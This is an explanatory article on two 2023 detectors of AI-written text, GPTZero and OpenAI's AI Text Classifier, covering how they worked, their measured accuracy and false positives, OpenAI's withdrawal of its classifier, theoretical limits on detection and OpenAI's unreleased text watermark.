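# GPTZero and OpenAI's AI Text Classifier: two detectors of AI-written text launched in January 2023

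## January 2023: how the two detectors worked and what they claimed

GPTZero and the AI Text Classifier are programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Edward Tian, a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton University, put GPTZero online in the first days of January 2023. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released the AI Text Classifier on 31 January and withdrew it on 20 July that year. Both programs were free, and both based their estimates only on the words of the text.

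ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It could answer take-home questions well enough to panic some educators, O'Brien and Gecker (2023) reported in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat using ChatGPT*. Seattle's public schools blocked it on school devices in December, and New York City and Los Angeles began doing the same around the new year. Plagiarism software was little help, because it looks for copied passages and ChatGPT writes new ones. Kendall Hartley, who teaches education at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found that ChatGPT's text "shows up as a zero" in such services, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Student Creates App to Detect Essays Written by AI*.

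OpenAI had already published a detector in 2019 for recognising the output of GPT-2, a much weaker ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. It released the detector at the same time as the largest version of GPT-2. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry, *roberta base openai detector*, OpenAI built it by further training RoBERTa, a small existing language model, to tell GPT-2's writing from human web pages. Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay* mentions a philosophy professor in South Carolina who reported using it to catch a student.

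### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and a higher score means that the text looks more like AI writing. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it as AI-written. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. In a school, a false positive puts an honest student under suspicion. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so fewer honest students are suspected but more AI-written essays go undetected. A true positive rate means little on its own, because a program that flagged every text would have a true positive rate of 100%.

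Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

These numbers are not enough to calculate how many flags are correct without the base rate, the share of checked texts that are AI-written. When very few essays are AI-written, even a good detector can flag more honest essays than AI-written ones, because there are so many more honest essays to check.

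### GPTZero's launch

Tian was writing his thesis on AI detection and already had some of the technology on his laptop when the winter break began. He wrote the app in a café in Toronto, over three days according to Castagnone's *Who is Edward Tian?* Sources disagree about the release date. The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism from AI bot ChatGPT* and Michigan Public give 2 January, Castagnone gives 3 January, and Tian later wrote in GPTZero's *Schools Out* that he had launched it on New Year's Day.

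The early user numbers are even less certain. Michigan Public reported that more than 30,000 people used GPTZero in its first week, while a later post by Tian puts the figure at half a million. The smaller number is probably more reliable because it was reported at the time. The traffic crashed the app, and Streamlit, the free platform that hosted it, gave Tian more memory to handle the load.

Tian said he wanted to counter AI plagiarism, and in the tweet that introduced GPTZero he wrote, "we as humans deserve to know!" He wanted to make the use of AI visible. He did not object to students using chatbots, and said the tool was not meant to stop anyone from doing so. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) traces public interest in detectors to GPTZero's sudden fame, after which many companies released their own. Some of these looked like copies of the old GPT-2 detector.

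### Perplexity and burstiness

The first GPTZero rested on two numbers, and perplexity is the more basic of them. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. A predictable word gets a high probability, an odd one a low probability. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

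perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the product is 1/64, and the sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Loosely, the uncertainty at each step is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. For another four-word sentence, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.02, the product is 1/50,000 and the perplexity is about 15. The first sentence, with its lower perplexity, looks more like machine writing because chatbots build sentences from words that a language model rates as likely.

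In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". The perplexity stays low if the next word is "assistant" and rises if it is "potato". As a rule of thumb, he says that a perplexity above 85 more likely than not means a human author, though he adds that the measure has no absolute scale. That rule would classify both of the four-word sentences above as machine-written, but four words are far too few to judge.

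The model that did the measuring was not ChatGPT. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero used an adapted version of GPT-2 for every text, whichever system might have written it. That only works as far as GPT-2 and ChatGPT find the same words predictable. (The paper's summary of GPTZero's rule has perplexity the wrong way round. In all of Tian's accounts a low value points to a machine.)

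Burstiness is GPTZero's term for how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. The same paper defines it as the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities, or their typical distance from the average. Suppose one text has four sentences with perplexities of 48, 52, 50 and 50, and another has 12, 95, 30 and 63. Both average 50, so average perplexity cannot separate them. But the first has a burstiness of about 1.4 and the second about 32, so GPTZero would take the first to be machine-written. Tian reasoned that a language model applies the same rule at every word, while people tire of their own phrasing and change it. The press, and sometimes Tian, explained burstiness more loosely as a mix of long and short sentences.

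Both numbers measure predictability, so they can mistake predictable human writing for AI text. Lab reports and cover letters, for example, follow standard patterns. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that academic prose, much like ChatGPT's, is formal, well organised and nearly free of grammatical slips, with few personal opinions. People writing in a second language may also keep to common words and simple constructions, and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* cites a 2023 Stanford study in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native writers of English. Famous passages are also predictable to a model that was trained on them.

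### OpenAI's AI Text Classifier

OpenAI's classifier was an existing language model that the company fine-tuned, or trained further, to tell human text from AI text using labelled examples of both. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes how the company made the examples. Staff split texts they believed to be human-written into prompts and responses, then gave the prompts to a variety of language models and collected what the models wrote. This paired each human response with an AI response on the same topic, because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise topics instead of authorship.

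*OpenAI releases tool to detect AI-generated text, including from ChatGPT* reported that the AI texts came from 34 systems built by five organisations. The human texts came from Wikipedia, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and answers people had written to help train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI acknowledged that some AI text might have slipped in among the human examples, since the web already contained a lot of it.

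Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Lama Ahmad, Scott Aaronson and Jan Leike signed the announcement. Leike then headed OpenAI's alignment team, which worked to make the company's systems safer. Aaronson was also working on a watermark for OpenAI, a statistical pattern put into text as a model generates it, which a matching detector can find later. "We don’t fundamentally know what kind of pattern [the classifier] pays attention to," Leike told O'Brien and Gecker.

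Users of OpenAI's classifier pasted in at least 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 words, and got one of five labels, but not the score behind it. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* gave the score thresholds for the labels and the share of human and AI texts that received each one when OpenAI tested the tool on a "challenge set" of English texts.

| Verdict: AI-written? | Score | Human texts | AI texts |
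|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

The bottom row holds the two figures from OpenAI's announcement, a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. OpenAI said that it had set the threshold high to keep false positives down. It had little room to lower the threshold without flagging many more human texts. Lowering it to 0.9, so that "possibly" also counts as a flag, raises the true positive rate to 54% and the false positive rate to 30%. At 0.45, the rates are 88% and 80%. Half of the human texts were rated "unclear". Even a verdict of "very unlikely" was weak evidence that a human had written the text, since only 5% of human texts received it, compared with 2% of AI texts.

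The classifier's AUC on the challenge set was 0.66, meaning that it would score an AI text above a human text about two times in three. On OpenAI's validation set, the AUC was 0.97, which is close to perfect. Developers normally draw a validation set from the same sources as the training data but hold it back from training, so it measures how well a classifier handles new examples of similar material. The gap between the two results means that much of what the classifier had learned was particular to its training material and did not carry over to the harder challenge set.

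OpenAI's older detector had an even larger drop, from 0.95 on the validation set to 0.43 on the challenge set. That is worse than guessing, because it means that, given a human text and a machine-written one, the detector more often than not rated the human text as the more machine-like. So OpenAI was right to call the new classifier a clear improvement on text from recent systems, though it was still weak. The Decoder also reported that the classifier did worse as the model that generated the text got larger, which is a problem for a tool meant to keep up with larger models.

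Nobody could tell from these figures how the tool would do on homework. OpenAI had not evaluated it on student essays, nor on texts that a person and an AI had written together. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI launches new tool to detect AI-generated text* added that the training text was mostly English by adults, which is not what a schoolteacher marks. OpenAI's own post listed six limitations:

1. The classifier is very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and it sometimes mislabels longer ones.
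2. It sometimes labels human writing as AI-written with great confidence.
3. It does much worse in languages other than English, and is unreliable on computer code.
4. It cannot judge very predictable text. A list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it down.
5. People can edit AI text to evade it. OpenAI could retrain it on successful tricks, but thought it unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long run.
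6. Classifiers of this kind are poorly calibrated outside their training data, so on unfamiliar text a very high score may go with a wrong answer.

The last of these is the most serious for teachers, because they would act on a confident verdict.

### What a flag was worth

Suppose a teacher runs 100 essays through OpenAI's classifier, and AI wrote 20 of them. With a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, the tool rates about 5 of the AI essays and 7 of the human ones as "likely" AI-written, so about 7 of its 12 flags are wrong. If the teacher also counts "possibly" as a flag, the tool flags about 11 AI essays and 24 human ones. A "likely" verdict would be right more often than wrong only if AI wrote more than about a quarter of the essays.

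OpenAI called the classifier "not fully reliable" in the announcement and told people not to use it as a primary decision-making tool. Leike said it "will be wrong sometimes". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already suggested that detectors might stay useful for only a few months. OpenAI said it was releasing the tool to find out whether such an imperfect detector was useful to people.

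Tian's figures sounded far better, though at first he had none. *Deepfake Text Detector Tool GPTZero Spots AI Writing* (2023), published within days of the launch, reported that he did not yet have enough data to measure accuracy. Later in January he told Tech & Learning, for its article *What is GPTZero?*, that the tool detected ChatGPT's writing more than 98% of the time, with a false positive rate below 2%. At those rates, the tool would catch nearly all 20 of the AI essays among the teacher's 100 and wrongly flag one or two of the others.

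The basis for the 2% was narrow. *ChatGPT: Student builds app to sniff out AI-written essays*, from the BBC, explained that Tian had fed GPTZero BBC articles by journalists and articles that ChatGPT had written from the same headlines. The BBC did not report how many. Professional journalism is much more varied than a formulaic school essay, and GPTZero seems to have been built on it too. *Right now, it’s hard to rely on apps that claim to detect ChatGPT writing* (Lall, 2023) described a change in February from training and testing on news articles to using student essays. If so, Tian had only the result of an easy test in January, closer in kind to the 0.97 OpenAI published for its easy test than to the 0.66 it published for its hard one.

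GPTZero's creator told Tech & Learning that he had built it over the holidays and that "I don't want anybody making definitive decisions." In his newsletter, in *new year, new features, new model*, he admitted that the first version did poorly on short texts, unusual cases and lightly edited AI writing. A new version, GPTZeroX, followed on 15 January and highlighted the sentences most likely to come from AI. GPTZero promised "higher accuracies" in its announcement but gave no number. The website's tagline at the time, "Detect AI Plagiarism. Accurately", would have given a teacher who saw only the website a very different impression from the newsletter.

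After the move to student essays, Tian said GPTZero correctly classified 99% of human texts and 85% of AI texts. The false positive rate had fallen to 1%, but the detection rate had also fallen, from the 98% he had claimed a month earlier. A stricter threshold and harder texts may each explain part of that drop, but the two percentages alone are not enough to separate these causes.

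## February to July 2023: the two detectors tested on the same texts

From February, teachers who suspected a student of using ChatGPT could check the same essay with GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier, and the two could give different answers. Journalists compared the tools first, using a few texts each, and university researchers followed with larger tests. Their results apply to the versions online in 2023, and GPTZero in particular was changing from month to month.

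### Press trials

The technology site Futurism looked at GPTZero alone in January, and Tangermann, in *There’s a Problem With That App That Detects GPT-Written Text*, judged it "not very accurate". A few days after OpenAI released its classifier, the technology site TechHQ tried both tools on five texts. TechHQ's *ChatGPT screening* gives all five of the verdicts from OpenAI's classifier:

| Text | OpenAI's classifier: AI-generated? |
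|---|---|
| News story by ChatGPT | Possibly |
| TechHQ story by a human | Very unlikely |
| Email from an AI sales tool | Unclear |
| Article from a publisher experimenting with AI | Possibly |
| Second article from such a publisher | Unlikely |

The last two rows cannot be used to score the classifier, because TechHQ did not know how much of those articles AI had written. On the other three texts, the classifier was right twice and undecided once. TechHQ's writer thought GPTZero did "a much better job", but reported its verdict on only one text, the sales email, which it labelled "may include parts written by AI". That was closer to the truth than the classifier's "unclear", though the whole email was machine-generated. One verdict is not enough to score GPTZero.

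In the week of 13 February, Brandon Gorrell of the newsletter Pirate Wires ran five texts, some written by him and some by ChatGPT, through six detectors. The Decoder's *AI text recognition* lists the verdicts on two of ChatGPT's texts, a description of zebras and a wedding invitation. GPTZero rated both as "likely to be written entirely by AI", and OpenAI's classifier rated both as "possibly" AI-generated. The other detectors were less consistent. Writer.com rated the zebra text 75% human and the invitation 13% human. The six detectors never clearly agreed that a text was AI-written, although all six were correct on some of the human texts. Gorrell also found that the results kept changing during the test, which made systematic scoring almost impossible.

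Two Australian academics, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane, gave OpenAI's classifier "a C– grade at best" in an article that ZME Science republished. They based the grade on OpenAI's published figures and had not run the classifier themselves. They called GPTZero "more promising" after it recognised a single ChatGPT essay about justice. After a website replaced about 14% of that essay with synonyms, GPTZero labelled it "most likely human written". OpenAI's classifier seems to have been judged more harshly because OpenAI was open about its results on a hard test, while GPTZero had no equally unflattering figures.

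Five texts can show that a detector makes a certain kind of mistake, or that two detectors contradict each other, but they give very little information about how often this happens. A detector that wrongly flags one human-written essay in five would still clear five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even a detector that clears all five human texts could have a false positive rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

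### Four university studies

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, tested only these two detectors. Lecturers at New York University Abu Dhabi supplied exam and homework questions with three student answers to each, and ChatGPT wrote three more. The researchers excluded purely mathematical answers, leaving 280 questions. GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of the student answers and missed 32% of ChatGPT's. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged only 5% but missed 49%.

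In the earlier example of a teacher with 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, GPTZero would flag about 14 AI essays and 14 human-written ones at these rates. OpenAI's classifier would flag about 10 AI essays and 4 human-written ones, a much better result than its performance on OpenAI's challenge set would predict.

Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, had a smaller sample but more control over it. Nine researchers each prepared six texts, none of which had ever been online:

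- one that they wrote in English
- one that they wrote in another language and put through a translation program
- two straight from ChatGPT
- one from ChatGPT that they edited by hand
- one from ChatGPT that they reworded with Quillbot, an AI paraphrasing tool

They gave all 54 texts to 14 detectors, most of them in March. When they counted only confident, correct verdicts, no detector reached 80%. Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to detect plagiarism, came first with 76%. GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier tied at 54%, with 29 such verdicts each. GPTZero flagged 9 of the 18 human texts, including 6 of the 9 translated ones, and missed only 3 of the 36 AI texts. OpenAI's classifier flagged no human texts but missed 16 AI texts.

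On this evidence, Weber-Wulff and colleagues called GPTZero unsuitable for academic use and advised against using any of the 14 detectors for that purpose. "These tools don’t work," Weber-Wulff said in MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023). But Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, who was not involved in the study, said that the detectors "are not all a complete disaster either".

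With only eighteen human texts, a detector that flags none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 15%. The researchers had produced both batches of nine plain ChatGPT texts in the same way, yet OpenAI's classifier confidently recognised two texts in one batch and seven in the other. When the researchers uploaded some documents again, they got different values.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* compared eight detectors in April, and GPTZero did worst. The human texts were 114 English assignments that computer science students had written years before ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged 52 of them (46%), more than any other detector, and recognised 9 of 20 ChatGPT assignments (45%). It was therefore about as likely to flag a student's work as ChatGPT's, so a flag did not help tell them apart. OpenAI's classifier got six of the human texts wrong and recognised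 12 of the 20 ChatGPT assignments.

The same study also tested ten student texts and ten ChatGPT texts in Spanish, and the two tools' tendencies were reversed. OpenAI's classifier got every ChatGPT text right and every student text wrong, while GPTZero got nine of the ten student texts right and every ChatGPT text wrong. OpenAI had warned that its tool did much worse outside English.

Liu and colleagues tested both tools on abstracts of research papers in computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. ChatGPT wrote some abstracts from the title alone, completed others from the first half, and polished others that a human had written. For each task in each field, the researchers drew 300 pairs of human and ChatGPT abstracts. GPTZero now labeled few abstracts as AI-written. It correctly classified 98.1% of the human abstracts but only 24.3% of ChatGPT's.

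Both detectors caught fewer abstracts when ChatGPT was given more human writing to work from. On average across the three fields, GPTZero caught 43% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written from a title, 22% of the completions and 8% of the polished ones. OpenAI's classifier caught 71%, 38% and 6%. The completions were harder to detect partly because they were short, and OpenAI's classifier was more often wrong or undecided on short texts. A person had supplied all the content of the polished abstracts, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them.

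To make the four studies comparable, the table counts "unclear" as no flag and GPTZero's "may include parts written by AI" as a flag. The only abstracts it includes are those ChatGPT wrote from a title and the human abstracts paired with them.

| Study | Human texts flagged: GPTZero | Human texts flagged: OpenAI | AI texts caught: GPTZero | AI texts caught: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 18% | 5% | 68% | 51% |
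| Weber-Wulff and colleagues | 50% | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* | 46% | at most 5% | 45% | 60% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 2.6% | 43% | 71% |

The figure is "at most" because the computing study counted "unclear" as an error, so its six errors for OpenAI's classifier may include texts that the tool did not label as AI-written.

### Paraphrased text

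Three of the studies paraphrased ChatGPT's texts with Quillbot, and their results seem to conflict. In the Abu Dhabi study, paraphrasing raised the share of AI-written texts that GPTZero missed from 32% to 95%, and the share that OpenAI's classifier missed from 49% to 98%. But in the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, GPTZero still flagged eight of the nine paraphrased texts, while OpenAI's classifier flagged two.

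Much of the gap probably comes from how hard the researchers tried to evade the detectors. Weber-Wulff's team used Quillbot once, on its default settings. Ibrahim and colleagues turned its synonym setting up to the maximum, ran each text through every available mode, and counted a success if any version got past the detector. Both detectors were free, so a student could do the same by checking each version before handing in the essay.

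In the computing study, GPTZero's accuracy on ten ChatGPT texts fell from 70% to 20% after paraphrasing, and that of OpenAI's classifier fell from 60% to 20%. But the GPTZero figures are misleading. The study converted verdicts into scores: 100% for "entirely written by AI", 60% for "may contain parts written by AI", and 20% or 0% for the two human verdicts. After paraphrasing, GPTZero's average score was 62%. If only two texts were counted as correct, that average is possible only if those two scored 100%, seven scored 60% and one scored 0%. GPTZero therefore still flagged nine of the ten texts, seven of them with the weaker verdict, which is close to what Weber-Wulff's team found. Under the study's own rule, any score above 50% should have counted as correct. If the main test contains the same error, GPTZero's 45% there is also too low.

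### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known finding about false positives concerns GPTZero but not OpenAI's classifier. It comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), the Stanford study that Bloomberg cited. In March the researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. One detector is listed as "OpenAI", but the web address beside it leads to the company's old GPT-2 detector.

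On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The paper's text has no separate rate for GPTZero, but all seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so GPTZero wrongly flagged at least 18 of the 91, or about 20%.

Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which fits the explanation that detectors mistake a limited vocabulary for machine writing. The comparison alone does not prove this, because the two sets of essays also differ in the writers' ages and in the task. Liang and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to change only the essays' wording, though it may have changed more than that. When they had it make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share of essays flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even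 though an AI had now edited them. When they had it simplify the word choices in the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

The closest evidence on how OpenAI's classifier treats English learners' writing comes from nine texts that Weber-Wulff's team wrote in other languages and translated by machine. The classifier flagged none of them, but nine texts is a very small sample, and machine-translated English differs from a learner's English.

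### How the undecided verdicts changed the ranking

OpenAI's classifier often answered "unclear", and its measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers scored that answer. Liu and colleagues counted it as wrong for both human and AI texts. By that scoring, the classifier was right about only 65% of the human abstracts, compared with 98.1% for GPTZero. But it labeled only 3% of them "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated, so its accuracy on human abstracts rises to 97% if "unclear" is not counted as an error.

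Ibrahim and colleagues treated "unclear" as a human verdict because a student is innocent until proven otherwise. That is a sensible rule for a school, but it counts every "unclear" on an AI text as a miss. In Weber-Wulff's test, the published point scores imply that OpenAI's classifier rated 10 of the 16 AI texts it missed as "unclear" and wrongly cleared only the other six.

GPTZero's reputation for false accusations depends on its weaker verdict, "may include parts written by AI". The point scores from Weber-Wulff and colleagues imply that all nine of its false accusations were of this kind. A teacher who acted only on the stronger verdict, that AI had written the whole text, would have accused none of the 18 human authors and caught 20 of the 36 AI texts. OpenAI's classifier had the same results with "possibly" and "likely" both counted as flags. The two were therefore equally good at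 telling human from AI writing on these texts, but GPTZero also often gave the weaker verdict. In the test on abstracts, where GPTZero answered only "human" or "GPT", it wrongly flagged almost no human writing.

Teachers had to rely on the wording on the screen, however, and Weber-Wulff's team thought a typical teacher would accuse a student based on a partly positive result. GPTZero also highlighted suspicious sentences, which may have made a weak verdict look better supported than it was.

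GPTZero caught more of the AI texts in two of the four studies, and OpenAI's classifier caught more in the other two. But in the three studies that used GPTZero's weaker verdict, GPTZero flagged human authors far more often than OpenAI's classifier did, at rates between 18% and 50%. For a school that mainly wanted to avoid accusing honest students, OpenAI's classifier was safer for texts in English, as long as teachers ignored "unclear" verdicts.

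## July 2023: why OpenAI withdrew its classifier, and whether AI text can be detected

OpenAI took its classifier offline on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch. It announced this only in a note added to the top of the January post, which said that the tool was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy". The press noticed the following week.

In that note, OpenAI promised much less for text than for audio and images. For text, it was "researching more effective provenance techniques". Provenance here means evidence of origin that a system records while it produces something, so nobody has to guess from the style later. For audio and images, OpenAI had "made a commitment to develop and deploy" ways for users to tell whether AI had made them. On 21 July, the day after the withdrawal, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The note's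 wording closely follows one of these, which did not cover text.

At the end of August, OpenAI published advice for teachers in which it said that AI detectors do not work. It said that no detector, including its own, had reliably distinguished AI text from human text, and that its own had mistaken Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence for AI writing.

### What had changed since January

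OpenAI had already published the classifier's low accuracy figures at launch. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) described the tool as "no longer sufficiently accurate", which implies that its accuracy had fallen, though OpenAI did not say so. Its accuracy may have fallen, since the classifier did worse on text from larger models and the larger GPT-4 had come out in March, but OpenAI published no new measurement with the note. The news site Voicebot guessed in *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector* that the tool was not improving fast enough to be worth supporting.

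OpenAI may also have closed the classifier without any drop in its accuracy. It had said in January that it was releasing the classifier to find out whether such imperfect tools were useful, and it may have decided that they were not. But OpenAI did not say what feedback it had received, and neither the note nor the press reports explain why a weakness it had known about from the start became a reason to close the tool in July.

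Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, wrote in a tweet quoted by Times Higher Education that if OpenAI had given up on detecting its own chatbots, with all its inside information, then "there's probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". This mattered to universities that used Turnitin. The company had recently announced that its detector had checked 65 million essays in three months, and it said that 98% of its customers had adopted it.

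### A limit on every possible detector

Walsh's pessimism already had some mathematical support. In March, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) had proved a limit on the AUC of every possible detector.

The limit depends on one number, the total variation distance (d) between human and AI text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines d as the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the share of AI texts that belong to a set and the share of human texts that do. One such set is all texts with a semicolon in the opening sentence. The distance is 0 if AI writes exactly as people do, and 1 if AI and people could never produce the same text.

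The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most d. If d is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

The limit on the AUC follows from the same fact. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 1/2 under it. The best conceivable detector has a line that runs d above the diagonal, which adds an area of d, except that the true positive rate cannot go above 100%. Cutting the line off there removes a small triangle with an area of d²/2. So

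AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

For d = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the best possible AUC stays below 0.7 whenever d is under 0.2. They expect d to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, and note that someone who wants to avoid detection can use a strong model to imitate human writing.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that d grows with the amount of text. They proved that as a detector sees more samples from the same source, d approaches 1 exponentially fast, however small it is for a single sample.

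Suppose that 55% of AI sentences have some feature, and 45% of human sentences do too. A detector that checks one sentence for it has an AUC of 0.55. In 100 sentences, an AI text will have the feature about 55 times and a human text about 45 times, each give or take 5, so checking all 100 raises the AUC to 0.92. With 400 sentences, it is above 0.99.

That is encouraging for anyone checking an account that posts hundreds of messages, but less so for a teacher, because a short school essay may have 16 sentences, for which the same feature gives an AUC of only about 0.7. The example also assumes that the sentences are independent and all come from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their result for dependent samples, but a student who mixes AI sentences with original ones breaks the assumption of a single source.

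The two results are compatible. The two sides disagree about whether models will close the gap faster than longer texts can reveal it, and no theorem settles that. There is some reason to doubt that the gap is closing at all. A reader's comment under Aaronson's post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, from August 2026, quotes an explanation of how Pangram, a commercial detector, works. According to this account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because their developers trained them only to imitate human text. Newer chatbots have also learned to prefer some ways of writing over others, and Pangram detects those preferences. The account favours Pangram's product, but companies do not train chatbots purely to write like people, which weakens the prediction that d will shrink.

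### What the classifier's failure proves

The formula also gives a minimum for d from a detector's measured AUC. OpenAI's classifier had an AUC of 0.66 on the challenge set, which is possible only if d was at least 1 − √0.68, or about 0.18. The classifier's verdicts give a higher minimum. With "possibly" counted as a flag, its true positive rate was 24 percentage points above its false positive rate, so d was at least about 0.24 on texts like those.

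These are minimums, because a better detector might have found differences that OpenAI's classifier missed. A weak result from this classifier therefore doesn't show that the texts were hard to tell apart. The distance also depends on which texts are compared. On OpenAI's easier validation set, the AUC of 0.97 implies a d of at least 0.75. On the research abstracts that Liu and colleagues used, the gap between the classifier's two rates implies a d of at least 0.68.

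So the withdrawal does not support Walsh's conclusion in theory. It is a stronger argument in practice, because OpenAI had money, talent and unlimited samples of its own models' writing. But most of OpenAI's inside information was of little use to this classifier, which had to recognise the output of 34 systems from the words alone. Only a company that runs a model can change how the model chooses its words, and OpenAI had already tried this.

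### The watermark that OpenAI held back

Scott Aaronson devised OpenAI's watermark in autumn 2022, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it.

A language model gives each candidate for the next word a probability, and the software then uses random numbers to pick one. Aaronson's scheme computes those numbers from a secret key and the preceding words, and they look random to anyone without the key. Each candidate gets a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where p is that candidate's probability.

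Suppose the candidates are "big", "large" and "huge", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the key gives them the numbers 0.40, 0.90 and 0.55. The values are then 0.16, 0.70 and 0.05, so the software picks "large". Over many choices, each word still comes up as often as it would without the key, so a reader notices nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers from the text, without the prompt, and check whether they are suspiciously high.

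The Wall Street Journal revealed in August 2024, based on internal documents, that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. OpenAI had run two surveys in April 2023, three months before it withdrew the classifier (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Willison 2024). In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

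OpenAI responded by updating an older post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said it had put audio and images first because people widely considered them riskier. It also confirmed that the watermark existed and listed its problems, which The Decoder (2024) summarised. The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but OpenAI called it "trivial" to remove by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or getting the model to insert a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI was also concerned about people who write in English as a second language and use ChatGPT to improve their own text. This differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found, because the detector would correctly identify ChatGPT's words, and the harm would come from what people concluded.

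Aaronson gives a different main reason. He says OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers who disliked the idea might leave for a competitor. He is not neutral about his own invention, but the survey question about rivals suggests that OpenAI was weighing this risk. The technical objections were also real, and Aaronson himself calls easy removal the main drawback of such schemes.

### Why a planted mark is easier to find than a style

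GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier had to rely on writing style, so their false positive rates depended on who the human writers were. A watermark detector has a narrower task, which *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* describes as testing whether a text came from one specific model.

This makes false positives far easier to control. A person writing without the key cannot favour words with high numbers, whatever their style or vocabulary. If the detector gives each word a score of −ln(1 − r), human text averages 1 per word. A 200-word human text will score about 200, and only one such text in a hundred will score above about 234. This threshold is calculated mathematically and is the same for a novelist and a student in a first English course.

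The theoretical limit on detectors does not prevent the detection of watermarked text either. Sadasivan and colleagues note that d can be close to 1 for such text, which allows an almost perfect detector. For someone without the key, the text is as hard to recognise as before.

However, the detector can recognise only text that carries its own mark. If it finds no mark, another company's model may still have written the text, or someone may have rewritten text that originally carried the mark.

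### The EU's marking duty and textGrain

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, which OpenAI had been unwilling to do alone. Their methods must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a website on constitutional law. Article 50(2) does not require a watermark in particular, and the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available techniques into five groups.

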